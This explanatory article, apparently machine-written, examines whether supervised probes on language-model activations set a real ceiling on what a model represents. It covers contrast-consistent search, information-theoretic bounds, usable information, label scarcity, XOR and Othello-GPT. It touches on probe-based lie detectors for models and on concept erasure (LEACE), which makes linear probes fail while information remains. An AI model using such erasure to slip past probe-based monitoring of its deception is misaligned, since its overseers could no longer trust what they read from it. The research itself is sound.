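# Is a supervised probe a real ceiling on what a model internally represents?

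## What is a supervised probe, and why is it called a ceiling?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network, usually a language model, to test whether some property of the input can be read from them. The property can be anything for which labels exist, such as a word's part of speech, a film review's sentiment or a statement's truth. Safety researchers are mostly interested in truth, because a probe for it might reveal when a model's output contradicts something the model has represented internally. Their papers often call the accuracy of a supervised probe, meaning one trained with labels, a "ceiling" because they treat it as the most that any method could get out of the model, but whether the name is accurate depends on what the ceiling is supposed to limit.

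### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token from the previous layer's vectors. These vectors are lists of numbers, often thousands long, and are called the model's activations. The output comes from the last layer, so whatever the model computes about a text on the way to its output passes through the activations, but nobody has assigned a meaning to any single number in them.

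Training a probe leaves the model as it is. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, describes the procedure: take a finished model, run texts through it, save the activations from some layer, and train a separate classifier to predict from them a property that people have annotated. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. For a yes-or-no property the usual classifier is logistic regression:

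p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability that the statement is true. The probe is linear because h enters only through a weighted sum. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far h lies along that direction.

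Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to make the log loss small on a set of labelled examples. The log loss of one example is −log p if the statement is true and −log(1 − p) if it is false. If the probe gives a statement a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 if the statement is true and 2.3 if it is false, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Researchers then report the score on a held-out test set of examples not used in the fitting. This is especially important with activations because a linear probe can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random, when the vectors have more entries than there are training examples.

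Accuracy is the share of test examples that land on the correct side of a threshold, normally p = 0.5. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negatives above positives. For example, if a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1, its accuracy is 3 out of 5. It ranks five of the six true–false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83.

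Probes with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at a fixed threshold. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested lie detectors on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics. Two of their linear probes had AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.62, but at the default threshold one flagged 96% of the lies and the other flagged none.

### How the labelled probe became the ceiling

A probe's score, such as the 87.8 in Belinkov's example, means little by itself. Some earlier studies compared such scores with a ceiling set by human performance, the best published system, or a dedicated model that was free to learn the task from the raw text. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used a supervised probe as the ceiling instead. The paper introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for answering yes-no questions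 from a model's activations without labels, since humans cannot reliably label questions they cannot judge. The probe gave CCS a score to be compared with.

CCS first turns each question into a contrast pair, which is the same question answered both ways, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, but the method doesn't require a label for which one. Running both texts through the model produces two activation vectors, h⁺ for the "Yes" version and h⁻ for the "No" version.

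These vectors differ in two obvious ways: whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No", and whether it is true. Only the truth is of interest, so Burns and colleagues normalised the vectors to remove the effect of the ending. They subtracted the average "Yes" vector from each "Yes" vector, and did the same with the "No" vectors. (They also rescaled the vectors, which mattered less.) After this, the "Yes" and "No" vectors no longer form separate clusters.

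What remains is to find w and b for a linear probe of the form given above, which assigns the two versions the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Without labels there is no log loss to minimise. CCS minimises the sum of two other losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as those of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so CCS adds a confidence loss, which is small only if one of the two probabilities is near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and answers yes if the average is above 0.5.

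Neither loss determines which side is "true", so a probe that gets every answer backwards can reach the same low loss as one that gets them all right. Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test set and kept the better one, so their accuracy figures for CCS depend slightly on the labels and cannot fall below 50%.

The explanation of why CCS works has since changed. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed the losses one at a time, using Llama-2-7b. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 87% to 81% without the consistency loss, and to 60% without the confidence loss, which was supposed to be only a safeguard. They attribute this to the confidence loss pushing the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, since truth is often one of these directions in contrast pairs. On some datasets, the result also depends heavily on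 the random starting weights. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71% over thirty starts, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Their own version solves for the direction in closed form and reaches similar accuracy without random starting weights.

Burns and colleagues ran the original comparison on six language models and ten datasets, covering sentiment, topics, textual inference, story completion, reading comprehension and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), with the two answers equally frequent, and split them 60/40 into training and test sets. They used activations from the last token in the last layer. Besides CCS, they tested "zero-shot" answers, meaning whichever answer the model gives the higher probability with no worked examples in the prompt. Since models tend to favour one answer regardless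 of the question, they also tested a calibrated version that moves the threshold until the predictions split evenly, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Finally, they trained logistic regression (LR) on both vectors of each pair, with the correct answers supplied, and wrote, "We treat LR as a ceiling since it uses labeled data."

| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
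|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 87.9 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression ("ceiling") | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

Logistic regression, the labelled probe, averaged 83.7%, CCS 71.2% and calibrated zero-shot 67.2%. The activations seemed to hold a good deal of information that neither CCS nor the outputs captured. The gap between logistic regression and the calibrated outputs was widest in T5, at about 26 points.

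T0 does not fit this pattern. Its calibrated outputs scored 90.5%, the same as the labelled probe. Burns and colleagues left T0 out of their averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets and some of the examples in the test splits. That is fair for testing whether CCS beats zero-shot, but T0 is probably the most interesting result for the question of a ceiling. It suggests that once a model has practised a task, its outputs can contain about as much information as a labelled linear probe gets from its last layer. Some of the gap in the other models may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the task rather than from knowledge missing from their outputs. Both T0 scores are also averages over datasets and prompts, so unless the outputs and the probe tied on every one, the outputs must have beaten the "ceiling" on some.

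There is good reason to expect the ceiling to hold for CCS. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ > p⁻. Because σ is increasing, this is the same as w·h⁺ − w·h⁻ > 0. The left side is a weighted sum of the two vectors, with weights w on h⁺ and −w on h⁻, and logistic regression on both vectors searches through all such sums. Logistic regression, guided by labels, could therefore have found any rule that CCS can find. But the model's outputs come from its own output layer, through a different computation, so there is no mathematical reason that their accuracy must stay below the probe's.

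The name stuck anyway. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that CCS picks up whatever feature is most prominent, whether or not it is knowledge, but they kept logistic regression as their ceiling for the same reason as before. Supervised probes have mostly stayed ahead on newer models too. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* that labelled probes beat label-free ones at judging text quality and common sense, though the two were about level at judging chatbot answers.

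The word "ceiling" is also applied to methods other than probes. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists both a "Supervised probe (ceiling)" and a "Golden few-shot (ceiling)", which puts correctly labelled examples into the prompt and reads the model's answer from its outputs. The two methods have different scores, so they cannot both mark the most that anyone could extract from a model. "Ceiling" here seems to mean little more than that the method used correct labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in much the same way for prompting and fine-tuning with correct labels. Its label-free method matched that ceiling on two benchmarks, one of grade-school mathematics and one of common misconceptions.

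### Three claims in one word

"Ceiling" can refer to three different claims, which are easy to confuse. In their main text, Burns and colleagues call a supervised probe a ceiling because it uses labels. In an appendix figure caption, they make a much stronger claim, calling the same kind of probe "the ceiling of all possible methods". The following sections discuss the three claims in turn.

The modest claim is that a linear probe trained on labels scores about as high as any linear probe could on the same activations, at the same layer and with the same dataset. Moustafa and colleagues mean something like this by their "upper-bound probe" for deception benchmarks, which they define as specific to a dataset. The labelled probe may not score the very highest, because logistic regression minimises the log loss on its training examples and another direction may do better on the held-out ones.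 The choice of layer matters as well. Burns and colleagues used the last layer for simplicity, although CCS did better in the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS performed best on an unmodified mathematics dataset, and the supervised probe might have done better at another.

A stronger claim is that if the labelled probe gets 84% right, the activations do not contain the information needed to get the rest right. Belinkov found this inference in several early probing papers. He quotes Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, who wrote in 2018 that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". It is a large step to conclude from the failure of one kind of classifier that every possible classifier would fail. The "all possible methods" caption relies on the same inference.

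The claim that matters most for safety is that the score measures what the model knows or believes. On this reading, the model knows the answers to 84% of the questions and is ignorant or wrong about the other 16%. Burns and colleagues were more cautious, noting that CCS needs a direction in the activations that a supervised probe could use to separate true from false. Such a direction exists only if the model can judge whether a statement is true and does so while processing the text, and they said it was unclear when these conditions hold. Moreover, the score measures agreement with the dataset's labels, which can differ from the model's beliefs. If a model firmly holds a common misconception, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would be marked wrong every time the misconception came up.

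## Does a probe's score limit the information in the activations from above or from below?

A probe's score sets a lower limit on how much information the activations contain about the label. A low score doesn't show that the information is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says low accuracy could mean either that the activations lack the information or that the probe is not expressive enough. The upper limit comes from the model's input text, so finding it doesn't require a probe.

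### The lower bound

The entropy of a label T, written H(T), is the average uncertainty about it in bits. A yes-or-no label that is "yes" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations R are known (R is the vector h in the probe's formula). It assumes an ideal predictor, which has the true probability p(t|r) of every label for every activation vector. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

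I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so nobody can compute H(T|R) directly. A probe provides an estimate of them, q(t|r), and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this to derive a bound. The probe's expected log loss on new examples is its cross-entropy, H_q(T|R). With logarithms to base 2, it splits into two terms:

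H_q(T|R) = E[−log₂ p(T|R)] + E[log₂ (p(T|R) / q(T|R))]

The first term in the sum is H(T|R). The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from using the probe's probabilities instead of the true ones. For example, if a statement is true with probability 0.8 and the probe gives it 0.6, the expected loss is 0.85 bits. With the true probability it would be 0.72 bits, so the KL divergence is 0.13 bits.

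The KL divergence can never be negative. This follows from the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x. Setting x = q/p and averaging over the labels gives Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ q − Σ p = 0, and the KL divergence is the left side with its sign reversed, converted to bits. The cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as the conditional entropy, and so:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

Suppose the labels are balanced, a linear probe has a held-out loss of 0.60 bits, and a nonlinear probe on the same activations has a loss of 0.35 bits. The linear probe shows that the activations contain at least 0.40 bits of information about the label, and the nonlinear probe raises that lower bound to 0.65 bits. The remaining 0.35 bits may be real ambiguity in the statements or information that a better probe would find, and we can't determine which from these scores.

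Accuracy also gives a lower bound. If a probe is right on 84% of balanced yes-no questions, Fano's inequality implies that the activations contain at least 0.37 bits of information about the answers. The log loss can give a much weaker bound for the same answers if the probe is overconfident. If the probe assigned 99.9% probability to every answer it chose, its loss would be 1.6 bits and the bound would be −0.6 bits, which is useless because information can't be negative.

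The bound holds for the expected loss over all examples, but researchers measure only the average over a finite test set. Burns and colleagues tested on 400 examples for most of their datasets. If losses on single examples have a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, the average over 400 has a standard error of 0.04 bits, so a measured bound of 0.40 bits could easily be 0.05 bits too high. Choosing the probe or layer with the best test score makes the overestimate worse, because the best score is probably due partly to luck.

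Since a better probe can only tighten the bound, Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the best-performing probe available, however complex it is. This went against the usual advice to use simple probes. Many researchers worried that a complex probe would learn the task itself, which is the concern behind selectivity.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) uses a lower bound to show that a model is not using information it has. If a probe's predictions have more mutual information with the correct answer than the model's output does, the activations must contain information that the output lacks. This holds without an estimate of the total information in the activations. However, the argument doesn't limit how much computation the probe can do, so a powerful enough probe could work out an answer that the model never computed, and the model would still count as failing to use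 it.

### The upper bound comes from the text

The data-processing inequality is a standard theorem in information theory. It states that computing something from a piece of data cannot add information about anything else. A model computes its activations R from a text S, so:

I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S)

The activations can hold less information than the text only if the model gives some different texts the same activations. If every text has different activations, the activations determine the text, and applying the theorem in the other direction gives I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R), so the two quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this was true of BERT, an early language model. They reasoned that there are infinitely many more possible vectors than sentences, so two sentences would be extraordinarily unlikely to share exactly the same vector.

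Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a decoder-only transformer, the type of model behind most current chatbots, has zero probability of giving two different prompts the same last-token vector when its starting weights are chosen at random. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't change this. The distance between the two vectors is such a smooth function of the weights (technically, real-analytic) that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. They could construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors, so the distance is zero only on a set with no volume, and random weights have zero probability of falling in that set. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts and found no matches.

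Researchers have even recovered the text in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues tried candidate tokens one position at a time until GPT-2 Small reproduced the observed activations, and reconstructed all 100 test prompts exactly. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search method and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. Both methods need the activations at every position, whereas a probe usually reads only one position.

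The proof has practical limits because it treats activations as exact real numbers, while computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no matches between different prompts' activations in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or when activations were rounded to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits. The most similar prompts also became harder to separate as the context grew longer. Another limit is that a decoder-only model reads from left to right, so a vector from the middle of a statement contains nothing about the rest of it.

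The equality implies that a perfect probe would measure the text and reveal nothing about the model. Given the activations for "Canberra is the capital of Australia", a predictor with unlimited computing power and a complete table of facts could recover the sentence and look up whether it is true. By the standard of mutual information, the activations therefore contain all the information about whether the statement is true. This holds even for a model with random weights that has never seen any text, because the proof covers untrained models too. Nikolaou and colleagues correctly write that if probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing", which contradicts the early papers that inferred missing information from low accuracy.

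Pimentel and colleagues accepted this consequence but still measured how much their estimates for BERT exceeded those for a simple control. They tested a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. The two tasks were to label each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object (a dependency label). The control was fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural-network probes with different settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The gain is how much lower the loss is with BERT than with fastText.

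| Task and language | Entropy of label (bits) | Loss with fastText | Loss with BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 (8.8%) |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 (−4.2%) |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 (1.2%) |

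For part of speech, BERT beat the control in only five of the eleven languages. For dependency labels it did so in all eleven, but by at most 12% of the label's entropy. The small gains for part of speech mostly reflect the fact that few words are ambiguous, so the word alone nearly settles the answer. (The control is a simple relative of the estimated floors in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026).)

The negative gains should be impossible, because BERT's vector for a word identifies the word and so must contain at least as much information as the word's fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attributed them to finite training data. A gain is the difference between two estimates, each with its own error, so unlike a single probe's score, it is not a lower bound.

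### Usable information

Mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract, which is why it cannot distinguish a trained model from a random one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is doing the extracting. It starts with a predictive family V, the set of all predictors that one is allowed to use. For linear probes, V contains every function σ(w·h + b). The conditional V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that any member of the family can approach:

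H_V(T|R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(T|R)]

H_V(T) is defined in the same way for predictors that see no activations. Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in loss that the activations make possible:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

A family must include predictors that ignore their input, as a linear probe does when all its weights are zero. This guarantees that usable information is never negative. If the family V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. Adding predictors to a family never raises the conditional V-entropy.

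The data-processing inequality does not apply to usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, the encrypted message and the plain text contain the same information about the topic. But an ordinary text classifier can extract almost nothing from the encrypted version and a lot from the plain text, so decryption creates usable information for that family of predictors. Similarly, a language model's layers can turn a property that depends on many words in complicated ways into one that a weighted sum can pick out, without adding anything to the text. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduces another measure of information for observers with limited computing power, and computation can create information by that measure too.

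In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues used this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They pointed out that a code that gives each sentence a unique integer has the same mutual information with any label as BERT's activations, although the activations are clearly more useful. They concluded that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information. A probe with a log loss estimates usable information, and choosing the family of probes amounts to a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property.

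On this view, the negative gains in the BERT experiment need not be errors. A contextual vector can make a word's identity harder to extract than a fixed word vector does, even when the identity is still there. Hewitt and colleagues therefore gave the probe both vectors and subtracted the score for the word vector alone. For the second layer of ELMo, an earlier model, this raised the layer's estimated contribution to predicting part of speech from 0.16 to 0.20 bits.

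Usable information also gives the word "ceiling" a precise meaning. The usable information for linear probes on a given layer and dataset limits every method that reads those activations with a weighted sum and a sigmoid. It doesn't limit nonlinear probes, other layers or the model's own output. In the example above, 0.40 bits for a linear probe and 0.65 for a nonlinear one are consistent because they are for different probe families. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information but low usable information. XOR is the standard example for linear probes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also treats whether information is present and whether it is linearly decodable as separate questions.

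One way to choose a probe family, rather than defaulting to linear probes, is to match it to the part of the model that reads the activations. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) built a probe with the same structure as an attention head, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different words. In BERT, this probe could extract up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about the grammatical structure of English sentences. Matching the probe to the component gives an upper limit on what that component could use, which is closer to a real ceiling. It doesn't show that the component uses that much, and none of BERT's own attention heads produced weights that looked much like grammatical trees.

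By this argument, linear probes are well suited to the last layer, because the model turns that layer's activations into output scores with a linear map. The argument is weaker for the middle layers, because the layers that follow them are nonlinear and may use information that a linear probe misses.

### The best linear probe and the one that researchers train

Even the linear ceiling is a property of the best possible linear probe, and a trained probe usually falls short of it. An appendix to the 2022 paper by Pimentel and colleagues divides the measured test loss into four parts:

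test loss = H(T|R) + expressivity error + training error + measurement error

Expressivity error is the loss added by restricting the probe to the chosen family. Training error is the further loss added when the trained probe is worse than the best member of that family. Neither can be negative. Measurement error comes from the finite test set and can be positive or negative. The linear probe's loss of 0.60 bits might consist of 0.10 bits of real uncertainty, 0.38 of expressivity error, 0.14 of training error and −0.02 of measurement error. The best linear probe would then extract 0.52 bits instead of the measured 0.40. Researchers only see the total, so they can't tell how much of the loss a better-trained linear probe would remove.

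One cause of training error is a shortage of labels. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, made the number of labels part of the definition of information. They imagined a predictor that starts with a prior over its own parameters and updates it on N labelled examples, d_N:

I_θ(R→T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

The first term on the right is the expected log loss on new examples without the activations, and the second is the expected log loss with them. As N grows, this Bayesian mutual information approaches the ordinary mutual information if the predictor can represent the true probabilities. Otherwise it approaches the usable information for the predictor's family. With few labels it can be negative, which means the activations make predictions worse. In the paper's experiments on English dependency labels, this happened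 with BERT and two similar models when data was scarce, because the probes overfitted the models' long vectors. The simpler fastText vectors improved predictions even with scarce data.

Recent results suggest that this problem can be large for safety probes. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 language models with between 32 and a million labels. They measured error as 1 − AUROC. For a probe that reads every layer at every token, the error of each model in the Qwen2.5 family on true and false factual statements roughly followed this curve:

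error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × D₀ / (D + D₀)

D is the number of labels, and D₀ is the number that takes the probe halfway from guessing to its floor. D₀ was 8,200 for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 240 for the largest, with 72 billion. With 600 labels, as in most of Burns and colleagues' datasets, the curve gives the largest model an AUROC of about 0.82, compared with the 0.94 that Wu and Wei measured with a million labels. It gives the smallest model about 0.52, compared with 0.82. Someone who tested the smallest model with 600 labels might well conclude that it doesn't represent truth.

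The shortfall is probably smaller for the ordinary linear probe on one token and one layer, because Wu and Wei found that it needs fewer labels to approach its floor. With many labels, however, the all-layer probe overtook it on Qwen2.5, so the number of labels can change which kind of probe does better.

Regularisation is another reason a trained probe may not be the best linear probe. It adds a penalty for large weights, which reduces overfitting and often improves the held-out score when labels are scarce. But the penalty also pulls the probe away from the weights with the lowest expected loss.

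Minimising log loss can also cost a probe accuracy. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, constructed an example in which this goes badly wrong. The following version has 100 statements, each with a single activation value:

| Activation value | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 45 |
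| +0.01 | 45 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 5 |

The rule "positive means true" classifies 90 statements correctly. Even with unlimited data of this kind, logistic regression learns the opposite rule, which classifies only 10 correctly. The 90 statements near zero get probabilities close to 0.5 under either rule, so switching rules barely changes their loss, but it greatly changes the loss on the 10 far from zero.

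Real activations are unlikely to be this extreme, but the most accurate linear probe is generally not the one with the lowest log loss. Ben-David and colleagues also note that finding the most accurate linear rule is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. For a large dataset that no linear rule separates perfectly, researchers therefore usually can't say how far a trained probe's accuracy is below the best a linear probe could achieve.

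## Do nonlinear probes find what linear probes miss?

Nonlinear probes sometimes find information that linear probes miss. In constructed cases, they can fully recover information that a linear probe misses entirely, but on the safety tasks researchers have tested, they usually gain only a few points. A linear probe can also fail because of the label researchers chose. In the best-known example, which used a transformer trained on the board game Othello, linear probes seemed to fail until researchers changed the label, after which their accuracy was nearly perfect.

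### XOR, step by step

Suppose an activation vector has two entries, x₁ and x₂, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is "yes" when the entries have the same sign and "no" when their signs differ, a condition called exclusive or (XOR). Together the entries determine the label, so they contain 1 bit of information about it, but either entry alone contains none.

A linear probe gives "yes" the probability p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). If all three parameters are zero, p is 0.5 for every input and the loss is 1 bit. To see whether any change would help, take the slope of the loss along each weight. It is proportional to the average of p − t times that weight's input, where t is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

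| x₁ | x₂ | t | p − t | (p − t)x₁ | (p − t)x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The p − t column and the last two columns each add up to zero, so the loss has no slope along b, w₁ or w₂. Because the log loss is convex in the weights, this point is its minimum. Logistic regression therefore converges to zero weights, and the usable information for linear probes is zero.

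A straight line can still achieve better-than-chance accuracy. The rule "yes if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" gets three of the four corners right, but no line gets all four. To do that, a line would need w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b to be positive, and w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b to be negative. Adding the first two expressions shows that b must be positive, while adding the last two shows that it must be negative.

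Every linear probe on this problem has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, including the one with 75% accuracy. Reversing the signs of both entries leaves the label unchanged but reverses the order of the scores, so each pair the probe ranks correctly has a mirror image that it ranks wrongly. The same probe can therefore seem to have found something when measured by accuracy and nothing when measured by AUROC.

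The product x₁x₂ is +1 at both "yes" corners and −1 at both "no" corners, so the nonlinear probe σ(c·x₁x₂) classifies all four corners correctly for any positive c, and its loss approaches zero as c grows. If the model computes this product and a later layer contains it as a separate entry, a linear probe on that layer will also succeed.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from only the list of previous moves, with one token for each playable square. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases.

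To test whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% in the best layer, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reached 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the random network. They concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

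They also tested whether the model used this information. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The moves were legal even on many boards that no legal game could produce. This seemed to be good evidence that the model used a nonlinear representation.

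Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* attributes the failure of linear probes on Othello-GPT to their labels. Linear probes worked when discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. If every disc changed colour along with the player, the legal moves would stay the same, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful to the model than colours.

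The formal write-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), reports 99.6% accuracy in the best layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figures from separately trained probes, with accuracy rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last three.

Linear probes fail on colour labels because a disc's colour is an XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and black is about to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is about to move. The direction in the activations that indicates a black disc on black's turn therefore indicates a white disc on white's turn, so the signal cancels out when a single linear probe is trained on all positions. Nanda suggested that the nonlinear probe had learned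 to read the two features and combine them. In support of this, linear probes trained only on odd-numbered moves, or only on even-numbered ones, were nearly perfect even with colour labels.

In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), Pranjal Garg re-analysed the released model using 1,000 new games and a baseline that needs no access to the model. The baseline learned to predict the state of each square from whether anyone had played there, which player, and how long ago. It did not compute which discs had flipped, so a probe must beat its accuracy to show that the activations reflect the flips.

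| Accuracy (%) | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | *How High Is 0.6?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 79.6 | 75.0 | 74 |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 98.3 | 98.7 | 89 |
| No-flip baseline, black/white/empty | – | – | 80 |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | – | 99.6 | 99 |
| Nonlinear probe, mine/yours/empty | – | – | 98 |
| No-flip baseline, mine/yours/empty | – | – | 81 |

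The linear colour probe scored 0.74, below the floor of 0.80, so its score is no evidence that the model computes flips. Knowing which squares are empty and guessing the colour of the rest would give a similar score of about 0.73, since about 46% of the squares were empty and half the guesses on the other 54% would be right. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.99 and recovered 92% of the headroom above its floor. The nonlinear colour probe recovered only 45%, but that figure is probably too low because Garg trained the probe on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the earlier studies used.

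The successful intervention by Li and colleagues could not have revealed the mistake. While it is black's turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing it from "mine" to "yours", so an edit aimed at either description changes the same thing in the model. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 positions by adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer. Wrong moves per position fell from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method. Interventions can show that a model uses what a probe has found, but they may not show which label describes it best.

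When a linear probe fails, it is therefore worth testing other labels before concluding that the representation is nonlinear. One test is to split the data by a second feature, as Nanda did with odd and even moves, and train a linear probe on each part. If both probes do well but point in opposite directions, the original label is probably an XOR of two features that the model represents linearly. The right second feature can be hard to think of. In Othello, the player to move is an obvious candidate, but for a label such as "deceptive" there may be dozens of candidates.

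There may also be no right answer about which label is the natural one. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of physics with a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects, because the law of gravity uses the square. The neuron represents squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly. A linear probe's score always depends on the label as well as the activations.

### Other reasons for a linear probe to fail

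Researchers can also remove a property from activations so that linear probes fail but nonlinear ones still work. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a formula for doing this without training, originally to stop models from using properties such as gender. After the edit, no linear predictor can have a lower log loss than one that always gives the same answer.

The guarantee requires only that the average activation vector be the same for every value of the label. In that case, no linear predictor does better than a constant one under any convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss over the examples with a given label is at least as large as its loss at their average vector. Since all the labels share that vector, a constant predictor that always gives the linear predictor's output for it does at least as well.

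The XOR data already meet this condition, because the "yes" corners and the "no" corners both average to (0, 0). The activations can therefore determine a label completely and still pass as perfectly erased. (The line that gets three corners right is not a counterexample, since the guarantee covers convex losses and accuracy is not one.)

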